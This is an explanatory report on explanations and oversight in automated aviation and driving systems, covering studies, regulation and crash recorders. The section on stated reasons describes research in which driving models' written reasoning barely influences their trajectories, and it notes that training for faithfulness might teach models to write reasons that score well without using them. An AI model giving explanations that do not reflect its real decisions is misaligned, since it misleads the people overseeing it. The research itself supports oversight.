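Air traffic controllers usually have more time than drivers, and they know exactly what a good decision looks like. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) showed controllers two software agents directing simulated traffic and asked the controllers to think aloud. One agent, Hawk, follows rules and decides one instruction at a time. The other, Falcon, calculates complete plans for many aircraft together and looks for the most efficient combination.

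When controllers selected an aircraft, the display marked the other aircraft that the agent had identified as limiting what the selected aircraft could safely do. Controllers already think about traffic in this way, so they could compare the agent's assessment with their own.

The comparison exposed a mistake by Hawk, which had marked an aircraft called TomJet as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it. The controllers saw that the difference in speed was only 12 knots, which they called "basically nothing". At that rate, two aircraft ten nautical miles apart would take 25 minutes to reach the five-mile minimum separation. Without the markings, the controllers would have seen an overcautious instruction and had to guess at the reason.

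The controllers knew which aircraft Hawk treated as relevant, but they were still baffled that it kept giving headings to another flight, AKK8, which they would have returned to its own navigation. Falcon showed its complete plans, which explained more but were "a lot to interpret". The controllers found Hawk, the simpler agent, easier to follow, even though it showed less.

The controllers also became more negative about an agent when they saw it repeat a mistake. This is a healthier response than the rising trust in Wang and colleagues' simulator, and expertise probably accounts for much of the difference. The findings are preliminary because the controllers watched a simulation without having to run the sector themselves, and there was no comparison group without the markings. The sessions show that the display can reveal an error to an expert, but they did not measure how many errors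 a busy controller would catch with it.

### Explanations that make wrong answers convincing

The main objection to explanations is that they can persuade people to accept an output whether or not it is correct. A reason makes an answer seem more considered, and people who read it may feel they have already checked the answer. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026), which discusses cars that talk with their drivers, warns that plausible wording can change people's confidence even when the system's competence stays the same.

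Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, provide evidence for this objection. Their system analyzes network traffic and flight data for signs of cyberattacks on drones. They asked 57 people to review the same 20 alerts after the event and decide whether the system's verdict on each was right. The verdict was right for 14 alerts and wrong for six.

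A third of the participants saw only the verdict. Another third could use a dashboard to look up which measurements had influenced the verdict and what would have changed it. The rest could ask a chatbot for the same information. Everyone made an initial decision and could revise it after using the tool.

| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the system | 74% | 86% | 89% |
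| Made the correct decision | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Changed a wrong answer when the system was right | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept a right answer when the system was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Dashboard and chatbot explanations both improved accuracy, but most of the improvement could have come from people agreeing with the system more often. The system was right in 14 of 20 cases, so someone who accepted every verdict without reading anything would have scored 70%. People with the dashboard scored slightly higher than that, and people with the chatbot barely exceeded it.

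The last row of the table matters most for oversight, because the person is there to catch the system's errors. Participants who had correctly disagreed with the system usually deferred to it once they had an explanation, and those with the chatbot nearly always did. Participants rated the chatbot slightly more useful than the dashboard, so a company that chose a tool by its operators' preference might pick the one that made them worse at catching errors.

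Nguyen and colleagues made the test harder by deliberately choosing alerts for which the system's stated confidence did not indicate whether it was right. A well-designed system would be less confident when it was more likely to be wrong. The participants had experience with AI but were not drone crews, who might have defended their own judgments more firmly. The participants also reviewed past alerts, with no aircraft in the air.

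### When checking is cheap

Defenders of explanations can reply that people rely too much on a system when checking it takes more effort than it seems to be worth. On this view, an explanation reduces overreliance if it makes errors quick to spot, but increases it if it only gives people more to read.

A simple calculation shows what this requires. Let *p* be the chance that the output is wrong, *q* the chance that a check would reveal the error, and *L* the loss if nobody catches it. A check is worth making if its cost *c* satisfies

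*c* < *p* × *q* × *L*

Suppose an uncaught error wastes ten minutes and a check reveals 80% of errors. If the system is wrong 30% of the time, as in the drone experiment, a check is worth up to 0.3 × 0.8 × 10 = 2.4 minutes. If the system is wrong once in 1,000 times, the same check is worth less than half a second. As a system becomes more reliable, a check therefore has to be quicker for operators to bother with it.

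In a car, an uncaught error can kill someone, so the loss *L* is very large and nearly any check is worth making. But looking away is nearly always harmless, so drivers are likely to behave as if *L* were small.

The markings on the controllers' display fit this reply. An experienced controller can tell almost at a glance that a 12-knot difference is harmless. Cockpit instruments work on the same principle. A pilot interviewed by Zhang, Liu and Hußmann in *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit* said he checks whether the hydraulic pressure is in the green range rather than reading the exact value.

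Participants could easily get an answer from the chatbot, but to find an error they still had to compare its account with the measurements, and its fluent summary gave them less reason to do so. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that designers add steps that make people stop and verify. Such steps would probably help operators catch more errors, but they also add work, and operators may learn to click through them as Tesla drivers learned to tug the wheel.

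The reply therefore addresses only part of the objection. Operators can make a quick check only if they know what the right answer looks like, as drivers and controllers often do. A person reviewing network data from a drone may not, and then even a short, accurate explanation gives them little to compare with their own judgment.

### When the stated reason is not the cause

Hawk used the same rules to choose its instructions and to produce its markings. With some newer driving software, there is no guarantee that the explanation reflects how the software chose its action. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, writes a sentence such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side", and produces a trajectory, the path the car should follow over the next few seconds. Readers will naturally assume that the sentence explains the path.

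An explanation may not help the operator, because a model can learn to write sensible explanations and choose good trajectories without basing either on the other. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, describes systems that produce both from the same visual features, without making the trajectory explicitly depend on the explanation. In such a system, the explanation can match the trajectory even though changing the explanation might not change the trajectory.

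Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested how much the trajectories of four driving models depended on the reasoning the models had written. They edited that reasoning, left the camera images unchanged, and had each model produce a new trajectory. For example, they changed a sentence about a truck so that it called for nudging right.

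Any change of wording might shift the path a little, so they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning. If *d* is how far an edit moves the path from the original, the effect of the changed meaning is

Δ = *d*(changed meaning) − *d*(paraphrase)

For example, if reversing the sentence's meaning moved the path by 50 centimeters and rewording the sentence moved it by 40, only 10 centimeters would be due to the meaning. The researchers compared this shift with the effect of blanking out the model's cameras. Changing the meaning had a small effect by comparison, across different models and sets of driving scenes.

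*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports a more extreme result. Models were given contradictory reasons for the same scene, including reasons for emergency braking, turning and accelerating hard. Their trajectories were nearly identical as long as they had either camera images or a record of the car's recent motion. The reasons had no measurable influence on Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model from Nvidia.

*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) reports a conflicting result from another test, the VLADriveBench benchmark, in which Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning did shape its actions, while that of another model, ORION, did not. The benchmark used a driving simulator, where a small change of path can alter what the model sees next and so grow into a larger one. That may explain some of the disagreement between the tests. For now, people supervising such a car can't safely assume that its stated reason is the real one.

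A car's written explanation can also stay the same when its driving goes wrong. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) cites a test of an earlier model, Alpamayo-R1, in which small changes to the camera image altered the car's actions and sometimes caused collisions. The explanations did not change, so an operator reading them would have had no warning.

The sentences may still be useful as descriptions of the road. "Stopped truck on the right" may be accurate even if it had no effect on the steering, and a driver can check it by looking. But the sentence is a poor basis for predicting what the car will do. The planned path, like the green line in Wang and colleagues' simulator, is a better basis because the car will try to follow it.

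Researchers are working on two remedies. *Drive the Thoughts* studies software that checks, while the car is driving, whether the reasoning and the trajectory agree. This check could catch a car that writes "stopping" and keeps going, but not one that stops for a red light and gives a pedestrian as the reason. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes training that rewards a model for faithful reasoning as well as accurate paths. Another model scores the faithfulness, so the driving model might learn to write reasons that score well without relying on them any more than before.

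### Seconds, minutes and training

An operator with only a few seconds to act has no time to evaluate a reason. A sound that gets the operator's attention, a word or two that identifies the hazard, or a mark showing where it is can help. Displays that are present before trouble starts, such as boxes around detected objects, have an advantage because the driver has already learned to read them. Most of the evidence for this comes from simulators, where people expect something to happen.

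Longer speech can interfere even when there is more time. In *Principles for 'intelligent assistant' systems in future flight deck design*, Saunders, Blundell and colleagues (2026) asked four professional pilots to try an assistant that works through the checklist for an overheating engine after the other pilot is incapacitated. The pilots disliked having it narrate its actions, mainly because the voice could mask other sounds they needed to hear. This is consistent with the finding that sound speeds up takeovers, since a chime lasts only a moment.

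The assistant's display listed the checklist items, colored the finished ones green, and showed a countdown of five to ten seconds before each new action so that the pilot could stop it. A countdown suits a checklist, where the next step is known in advance, but MCAS would have needed to act within seconds to do the job Boeing gave it.

When operators have minutes to respond, explanations are worth the time they take, especially if the system does something the operator would not have done. One of the pilots in the interview study wanted to know why a system recommended something he disagreed with, so that he could change his mind or overrule it. A system that explained every routine action would waste his attention. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) similarly recommends saving fuller explanations for planning and for uncertain situations, because people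 doing a familiar task can often infer the system's intent from its actions.

The NATS engineers had hours to respond and already knew the shutdown's effects, so the reason for it would have been more useful to them than a forecast.

Some explanations of a system's general limits, such as Ford's 65 mph rule or the way VNAV levels off below its calculated path, are useful only before anyone starts driving or flying. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a way for people to explore such limits. In its example, an inspector asks a robot in a nuclear waste store why it can't go to a certain point. The software runs the instruction through its decision-making without moving the robot, finds the rule that blocks it, and reports that the point is too close to a storage drum.

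Before driving, a Ford owner with a similar tool could ask whether the cruise control would slow the car for a stopped vehicle at 75 mph, and learn that it would not. Luckcuck and colleagues have not tested whether this improves anyone's supervision, and the Mountain View driver's case suggests that knowing a limit may not be enough. Du and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers who heard the reason for a takeover request after it happened felt that they understood the car better, but did not trust it more.

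The robot's answer is reliable because the software produces it from the same explicit rules that govern the robot's high-level decisions. Ford's speed threshold is also an explicit rule, so software could report it accurately. A learned driving model may have no such rule. If an owner asked what it would do on approaching a stopped car at 75 mph, it might give a fluent answer that had little to do with how it would drive.

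## What rules require the operator to be told

Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and Ford left its 65 mph rule out of the owner's manual. Manufacturers can largely decide what to leave out unless a regulator requires them to include it. European regulators have begun to ask for explanations of what automated systems do while they are operating. They ask this mainly of manufacturers whose systems use machine learning, which infers how to behave from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. In aviation, these requests are still guidance and proposals. For cars, a binding United Nations regulation covers partial automation in many countries, but not in the United States.

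### How much authority the AI has

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems into levels, currently 0 to 3, by how much authority they have (EASA, 2026). These levels are unrelated to SAE's levels for cars. Most of the examples below come from the second issue of EASA's concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*.

| EASA level | What the AI does | Example | What the user needs explained |
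|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyzes information without dealing with a user | Background data processing | Nothing |
| 1A | Improves what the user perceives | Enhanced display of nearby traffic | No more than with existing systems |
| 1B | Helps the user decide | Suggests where to divert | Enough to make the decision |
| 2A | Carries out agreed tasks toward the user's goal | Sets up the aircraft for landing | Enough to work alongside it |
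| 2B | Shares a goal and discusses strategy with the user | Virtual copilot | Enough to negotiate with it |
| 3A | Acts independently, but a person can override it | One ground operator with several drones | Enough to override it |
| 3B | Acts with no user at all | Fully autonomous flight | Nothing |

EASA reasons that nobody needs an explanation at Level 3B because there is no end user. That overlooks people who have to deal with the aircraft without using its software. The controller who closed the airport for the King Air did not use Autoland but still needed to know what it would do and why.

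### What counts as an explanation

Issue 02 of the concept paper, from March 2024, shows what EASA is likely to ask for when companies seek approval, but it is not binding. In its 2023 AI roadmap, EASA wrote that it was already applying its first concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a particular design.

The central objective is for an explanation to let the user judge whether the system's decision or action is appropriate. The message "Car is braking" would not meet this objective because it doesn't help a driver judge whether the car should be braking. EASA suggests that an explanation might include the system's goal, the features of the situation it considered, its sources of data and any trade-off it made between risk and cost. For example, if an assistant recommends a diversion because of weather, the pilots may need to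 know whether it used the aircraft's radar or some other source.

How much detail an explanation should give depends on the user's expertise, the time available and, more questionably, the user's trust in the system. EASA observes that people may accept a shorter explanation if they trust a system and want a longer one if they don't. That is probably true, but a designer who set the level of detail this way would give the least information to the operators most likely to rely on the system too much.

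EASA wants users to have information before any action that affects how the operation proceeds. Its example is a system that can lower the undercarriage. The crew should know before the system does this, because it changes the aircraft's performance. Information about longer-term strategy can come during the action. In a time-critical situation, EASA sees "no need or benefit" in explaining in real time and would leave the explanation until afterward.

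Elsewhere, however, EASA recommends concise explanations for time-critical situations, so a designer could cite the document to justify either a short message or none. The difference would have mattered with MCAS because each activation lasted only seconds. A company could have called it time-critical and shown the pilots nothing, even though the Lion Air crew struggled with the system for minutes.

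Under other objectives, the system should check that its inputs are within the conditions it was designed for, estimate its confidence in its output, and warn the user about unsafe operating conditions early enough for the user to act. Training should cover how to respond to these warnings. Such a warning can help even when the system has not recognized the hazard ahead, and the drivers in the fatal Tesla and Ford crashes never received one.

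The software still has to detect faulty inputs. A simple range check would probably have caught the 75-degree angle-of-attack reading on the Ethiopian aircraft, but it might have missed the error on the Lion Air aircraft, whose sensor read about 21 degrees too high.

EASA also wants explanations to be valid, but it states this objective in one sentence and gives no method for meeting it. Validity may be the hardest objective for a learned system to meet, since the written reasons produced by the driving models had little effect on where they steered.

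### From guidance to rules

On November 10, 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which would create detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, according to EASA's summary. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the outline of the rulemaking task, bases the work on Issue 02, so the objectives on explanation would move from advice toward something a regulator formally assesses.

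Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA's proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, and that a second proposal would write the framework into the regulations for each area of aviation. Until then, companies have a general standard but no rule applying it to their aircraft or control room. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on September 10 that comments had closed in March and that EASA had yet to respond to them. EASA does not appear to have adopted either proposal since.

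EASA released proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds Level 3, on June 3, 2026, and took comments until August 12. In Level 3 operations, the user may be remote or not present at all (EASA, 2026). *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby.vercel.app, 2026), a personal blog post on the opening chapters, describes two kinds of oversight for this level. In remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, a separate system monitors in place of a person.

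Remote oversight has the same weakness as Waymo's requests for help, because both depend on the system detecting its own difficulties. The alert must also include more explanation than a cockpit message, since the person receiving it has not been following the flight. With delegated oversight, nobody gets an explanation in time to act on it. A good automatic monitor might well be safer than a bored human one, but EU law calls for human oversight.

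### The EU AI Act

That expectation comes from Article 14 of the AI Act, a 2024 law that places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), overseers must know what the system can and cannot do, guard against automation bias and read its output correctly. They must also be able to reject or overrule that output and shut the system down. Under Article 26, organizations that use the system must assign oversight to staff with the competence, training and authority to do it.

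Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require that the operator be given a reason for each action. A system could have good instructions, a readable display and a stop button without showing the operator why it turned left. But an operator who has to interpret the system's output correctly will often need some kind of reason.

A paragraph in a manual may formally satisfy the duty concerning automation bias, but it is unlikely to remove the bias, because the effect can be large. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

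Under the same paper's interpretation, Article 14 requires that a person be able to override the system but doesn't require that person to be present, so remote oversight could comply. Delegated oversight is harder to reconcile with the article unless someone can still stop the aircraft's software or its automatic monitor.

Article 14 does not apply directly to aircraft. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts aviation rules about AI safety components. A law of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, adds the same wording to seven articles of the aviation regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). This duty is weaker than a duty to apply the requirements. It lets EASA adapt Article 14 to a cockpit but doesn't give pilots a right to an explanation.

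The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Aircraft are among those products, but the practical date for them depends on when EASA finishes its own rules.

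Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt from them unless its design changes significantly. If EASA adopted a similar exemption, it would last a long time, because airliners often fly for more than 20 years.

### What cars must show the driver

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers "driver control assistance systems", which are Level 2 systems. The EU and many other countries approve cars under UN regulations.

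The car must show whether the system is on standby or active, which maneuver it is carrying out, and when the driver needs to act. It must warn the driver about failures and any limits it detects. If the system initiates a maneuver, such as a lane change, the car must announce the maneuver first. It must also monitor the driver's attention and warn drivers who look away for more than five seconds. Manufacturers must describe the system's limits in plain language, and their marketing may not mislead buyers about its abilities.

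Most of this information covers what the car is doing and what the driver must do, rather than why the car is doing it. For Ford's owners, the duty to describe the system's limits would probably have been the most useful part, because an honest description would mention that above 65 mph the cruise control does not respond to stationary vehicles. The five-second warning would have helped the San Antonio driver little, because his car already had one.

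The United States has no federal safety standard for Level 2 systems, so no federal standard specifies what they must tell the driver. Manufacturers certify their own cars against the standards that exist, and NHTSA can seek a recall if it finds a defect, usually after people have crashed. Tesla enlarged its attention warnings during an investigation that came to cover 956 reported crashes. The NTSB has recommended that NHTSA require better driver monitoring. However, American manufacturers can introduce a better display without waiting for approval.

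### What the pilots' associations want

The European and international pilots' associations, ECA and IFALPA, want stricter limits than EASA has proposed. Their joint position, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, would let AI present options to a pilot but never a fixed outcome. The pilot would see how the system had selected the options and the system's confidence level, and would then choose one or none and start any action. Pilots could override any automation that acts on an AI system's output. The associations consider "black box" systems, whose decisions nobody can trace, unsuitable for aircraft, air traffic control or maintenance.

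The associations argue that people who remain accountable for the outcome must keep a matching degree of control, understanding and authority. This addresses Pritchett's complaint that pilots can delegate authority but not responsibility, because it means that authority should stay with the pilot too. The associations also worry that when a pilot and an AI system share a decision and liability is unclear, the pilot may choose the course that is easiest to defend instead of the best one.

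Their position conflicts with EASA's Level 2, where AI can act automatically under human oversight. In its response to NPA 2025-07, the European association warned against giving AI operational authority, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. But taken literally, the options-only rule would also forbid an AI version of Autoland, which has to act because the pilot may be unconscious. And a list of options isn't necessarily easier to check than a single recommendation, since a pilot in a hurry may take the first one.

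The associations also object to regulators trying to create trust in AI, because they think trust should result from transparency, certification and training. Their objection is reasonable, since EASA lists reinforcing trust as one reason to explain an action afterward. Trying to reinforce trust can produce trust that isn't warranted. In Wang and colleagues' simulator, displaying the car's planned path raised drivers' trust even though the car had failed in every test event.

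### Would the rules have helped at Melbourne?

If we imagine that VNAV was a machine learning system at Level 2A, the Thai Airways descent into Melbourne is a fair test of EASA's objectives, because the crew had some time to think. The autopilot raised the nose at 20:15:47, and the crew abandoned VNAV 18 seconds later.

Leveling off changed how the descent would proceed, so the crew should have been told beforehand. To let the captain judge whether the action was appropriate, the message would have needed to include a reason, such as "Below path, leveling off to meet it," which takes about three seconds to say. Even if the message had come only as the nose rose, he would have had 15 seconds to compare it with the path on his display. A good design that met the objectives would therefore have given him a usable reason in time.

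A poor design might also have passed. EASA lets the manufacturer decide how much detail to give, and it accepts that pilots can work out some reasons from their training, which it calls "latent explainability". A manufacturer could therefore argue that a trained captain needs only the new mode code. That argument should fail EASA's own test, because the code did not help this captain judge the action, but someone would have to notice the problem before certification. A simulator trial in which pilots reached the path from below for the first time would probably have exposed it.

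None of these objectives would actually have applied to VNAV, because it follows rules that programmers wrote and Issue 02 covers only machine learning. Proposed Issue 03 adds symbolic AI, which reasons from a store of knowledge, but according to the blog post, EASA distinguishes this from traditional programs with handwritten rules. Conventional cockpit software comes under an older standard, CS 25.1302, whose guidance includes when to tell pilots what a system is doing, though that standard is newer than the 777's design. MCAS and the Qantas A330's flight computers also used conventional software, so the new explanation requirements would not have covered them.

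### Cost and feasibility

Displaying a message like the one for VNAV is easy, but proving that an AI system behaves as declared and recognizes when it is outside its limits is harder. EASA wants evidence that there are no safety gaps within the system's operating conditions. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes providing this evidence as a significant engineering hurdle.

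One method EASA suggests is to divide the operating conditions into cells and examine each cell. If there are *d* conditions, such as altitude, speed and visibility, and each has *k* ranges, the number of cells is

*k*ᵈ

Five conditions with ten ranges each give 100,000 combinations, which a company running one simulated test per second could cover in about 28 hours. Ten conditions give 10 billion combinations, which would take about 317 years at the same rate. Running many tests in parallel would shorten this, but a system that works from camera images has far more than ten inputs.

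Old equipment is another obstacle. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), AI for air traffic control has to work with radar, communication and data systems that are decades old, under rigid software certification standards. A new display can't explain an action using data that the old systems don't provide.

Companies can also complain that they don't yet know what to build. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that support the AI Act's high-risk rules. By October 2026 they had published one of these standards, on quality management. European Parliament Research gives this delay as one reason the rules were postponed to 2027 and 2028.

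EASA limits the work required by matching it to the risk and to how much people rely on the output. For example, a tool may need no formal qualification if someone independently checks everything it produces. According to the blog post, Proposed Issue 03 would also allow a less demanding assurance level for AI that demonstrably makes operations safer overall, but not where a failure could be catastrophic. This is reasonable because keeping a useful system out of service can also lead to deaths. But a company could use an optimistic estimate of the benefit to avoid some of the work that would have tested that estimate.

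The cost argument is much weaker for information that a manufacturer already has, such as Ford's 65 mph rule. Boeing also knew what MCAS did, but disclosing it might have led regulators to require more pilot training, at the airlines' expense.

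## Reconstructing an automated action after an accident

An operator who gets no explanation during an automated action may still get one afterward if the machine recorded enough data. Investigators need the sensor inputs, the software's interpretation of them, its mode and the commands it gave. They also need to know what the displays showed the operator and what the operator did.

If one of these records is missing, accidents with different causes can look the same. When a car hits a truck without braking, the camera may have been blinded, the software may have misclassified the truck as a bridge, the driver may have switched off emergency braking, or the brakes may have failed. The Ford that crashed in Philadelphia saved part of each record, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

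| Record needed | What the Philadelphia Ford saved from before the crash |
|---|---|
| Sensor inputs | Small images of the road, one per second, for 2 s |
| Interpretation | Detected vehicles, their distance and the software's confidence, for 2 s |
| Mode and commands | Hands-free mode, with no request to brake |
| What the driver was shown | An alert 26 s before impact, and a request for a collision warning in the last 0.2 s |
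| What the driver did | Pedals, steering and direction of gaze for 5 s, and one photograph |

Comparing two of these records can show where a failure occurred. From 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact, the interpretation record reads "No vehicle", but the image from one second before impact shows a car about 100 feet ahead. The camera had therefore captured the car, but the software had not recognized it. The records also show that emergency braking was switched on but never requested, so neither the driver's settings nor the brakes were at fault. They do not show why the software missed the car.

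Investigators also have to know how a log works. In those same rows, the type of vehicle is given as "Moving", which is the default value when the software detects nothing. An investigator who didn't know this could conclude that the software had mistaken a stopped car for a moving one. The request for a collision warning also doesn't prove that the driver got one, because the module does not record whether the car carried out the request.

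Investigators have to put all the records on one clock. Police put the Philadelphia crash at 3:20 a.m., while the car's data put it at 3:16. The alert came from a separate data program, so the NTSB had to line up the alert's time stamps with those of the driver monitoring module. At 71 mph, a one-second error shifts the car's calculated position by 32 meters, which could make a late warning look timely.

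### Flight recorders and car recorders

Airliners carry recorders designed to help investigators reconstruct accidents. US rules require newer airliners to record 88 kinds of data, including autopilot modes, and to keep at least the last 25 hours. A separate recorder keeps at least two hours of sound from the cockpit.

A car's event data recorder, usually part of the module that controls the airbags, mainly records how the car moved just before and during a crash. US law doesn't require cars to have one, although NHTSA estimates that 99.5% of 2021 models had one. Cars with a recorder must store data such as speed, but they don't have to store anything about partial automation. Ford added other recorders voluntarily.

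| Recorder | Time kept before a crash | What it holds about the automation | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner's flight data recorder | At least 25 hours | Autopilot modes and settings | Investigators |
| Ford's airbag module | 5 s | Whether emergency braking was on and requested | Police |
| Ford's driver monitoring module | 5 s | Where the system judged the driver to be looking | Ford, with a tool from its supplier |
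| Ford's BlueCruise module | 2 s | Mode, detected vehicles and warnings | Ford |
| Ford's telematics | Varies | Changes of mode and alerts | Ford |

Telematics are data that a car sends wirelessly to its manufacturer. One Ford program collected data from the car every second on approved highways, but its data end five and a half minutes before the San Antonio crash and include none of the Philadelphia trip. A second program sent a short record whenever the driver monitoring system changed state, for example to issue an alert. Its last records came six seconds before the San Antonio crash and 23 seconds before the Philadelphia crash. Ford designed both programs to evaluate BlueCruise, not to investigate crashes.

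Tesla's cars send a fuller set of data, called a snapshot. *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (US District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) describes how the car's computer compiles and compresses the data and sends them to Tesla. The company can then make a video showing what the car's systems detected and commanded in the moments before the crash.

A cockpit voice recorder often gives investigators evidence of why a crew acted, because pilots talk to each other about what they are doing. Neither Ford's recorders nor Tesla's snapshot supplies such evidence. A driver alone in a car usually leaves only a record of pedal and steering wheel movements.

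### The crash in Katy

At about 8:03 p.m. on June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 was traveling along a 30 mph residential street in Katy, Texas. The car went straight through the intersection at the end of the street, where drivers have to turn right, and crashed into a house at more than 70 mph, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, according to the Associated Press article *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026).

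The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report released on July 15, confirms that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised). But data recovered from the car show that he then pressed the accelerator to 100%, which overrode the system, so he and not the software commanded the speed. A log that recorded only whether the system was engaged would have seemed to support the driver's account.

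Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, had already made this point on X on June 22. According to Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026), he gave the speed as 73 mph and added that the accelerator was still pressed after the crash. If the car started at 30 mph and accelerated at 4 m/s², a brisk but plausible rate for this model, it needed 4.8 seconds and about 110 meters to reach 73 mph, so the driver probably held the pedal down for several seconds.

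The pedal reading can't show why the accelerator was pressed, because it would be the same if the driver wanted to go faster, mistook the accelerator for the brake, or lost consciousness with his foot on the pedal. He said he had turned on FSD while changing the music and then "passed out". Authorities found no alcohol in his system. He did not brake in the final minutes, but this is weak evidence of his state because a driver using FSD may have no reason to brake for that long.

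The driver's phone contained searches such as "tesla fsd too timid", according to Engadget's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter for Texas crash that killed a woman*. Someone who finds the system too slow may well press the accelerator to speed it up. That makes a deliberate press more plausible, but it doesn't explain why he would keep the pedal down as the car headed for a house.

More detailed data could narrow down the cause. A pedal that went down in a tenth of a second suggests a different cause from one that went down gradually, and cabin video, if the car saved any, might show whether the driver's eyes were open. The preliminary report does not state how long he pressed the pedal, what the car displayed, or whether he or the software was steering. Who or what was steering matters because the car went straight where it should have turned.

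The Associated Press's inference that the software was not to blame is therefore reasonable for the speed but premature for the crash as a whole. Prosecutors formally charged the driver with manslaughter on July 1, the local news site Covering Katy reported. The NTSB was still determining the probable cause in July and does not appear to have published any findings since.

### What the Fords left out

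Tesla's data showed within days who had commanded the speed, but Ford's records left simpler questions unanswered after a two-year investigation. They didn't show whether the feature that adjusts the car's speed to the limit was on, or what limit the car had read, so the NTSB could only infer that the feature was off in Philadelphia. Recording a yes-or-no value for the feature's status and a number for the limit would have answered both questions.

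In San Antonio, the BlueCruise module recorded nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that the module had suddenly lost power, but the car's hazard lights were flashing when police arrived, so at least part of its electrical system still worked. The NTSB never found out why the module had recorded nothing.

The records also showed the driver in more detail than the road. The photograph of the San Antonio driver was 1280 by 963 pixels, while the Philadelphia car's images of the road were 120 by 160, about a sixty-fourth as many pixels. Such records make it easier to establish that a driver was inattentive than to determine what input the software had.

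No federal rule required Ford to record better data. After the Williston crash, the NTSB recommended in 2017 that the government define the data needed to understand automated driving and require manufacturers to record them. In December 2024, NHTSA extended the required length of event recordings from 5 seconds to 20, but it still did not require any automation data. The agency's fall 2024 agenda included a plan to consider requiring some, but it dropped the plan in 2025.

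The European Union has required more of recorders in new models since July 2022 and in all new passenger cars since July 2024. According to the NTSB, these recorders must store the state of every safety and accident-avoidance system for the 30 seconds before a crash. A 30-second record that included alerts would have captured both alerts the San Antonio driver received. A 20-second record would have missed the first, which came 29 seconds before impact.

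The NTSB now wants event data recorders in new Level 2 cars to store, at a minimum, whether the system was available and engaged, whether it had blocked activation, what alerts it gave and what faults it had. Investigators could use these records to answer most questions about the car's mode and what the driver was told. The records would be less useful for explaining why a car failed to recognize an obstacle, because the minimum list includes neither camera images nor the objects the software had detected.

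### Crashes the manufacturer never hears about

NHTSA's Standing General Order, issued in 2021, requires manufacturers to report certain crashes if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. These include crashes in which someone died or went to the hospital, an airbag deployed, or the car hit a pedestrian. The NTSB also lists crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed, but Consumer Reports says an amended order no longer requires manufacturers to report Level 2 crashes solely because a vehicle was towed.

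Manufacturers can report only the crashes they know about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash 13 days later, when its staff saw the driver's post on an owners' forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB contacted Ford because a state police officer had asked the agency about BlueCruise.

The Philadelphia car started an automatic emergency call two seconds after impact. The data Ford received from this system did not show whether BlueCruise was on, and Ford's other telematics did not show whether an airbag had deployed. Ford was therefore collecting parts of the information needed to identify a reportable crash, but in separate programs designed for other purposes.

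As a result, reporting varies greatly between manufacturers. By the end of 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, and Ford had reported 35. Telematics was the source for 83% of Tesla's reports but, based on the NTSB's percentages, for only about a quarter of other manufacturers' reports.

Tesla's drivers may also use these systems more often, or on harder roads, so the gap does not measure how many crashes other companies miss. But more than half of the 2023 models from nine other large manufacturers had the steering and speed control that make up a Level 2 system. Such a large fleet seems very unlikely to have had so few reportable crashes. The NTSB concluded that the database probably does not reflect the full number and recommended that new Level 2 cars notify their manufacturers automatically.

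Independent investigators examine few of these crashes closely. The Associated Press counted 46 special NHTSA investigations of crashes involving Tesla's systems in a decade. For most others, regulators depend heavily on what the manufacturer recorded and chose to check. In *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), NHTSA asks the White House budget office for approval to reinstate the reporting program, with changes, for another three years.

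### Replaying a learned model

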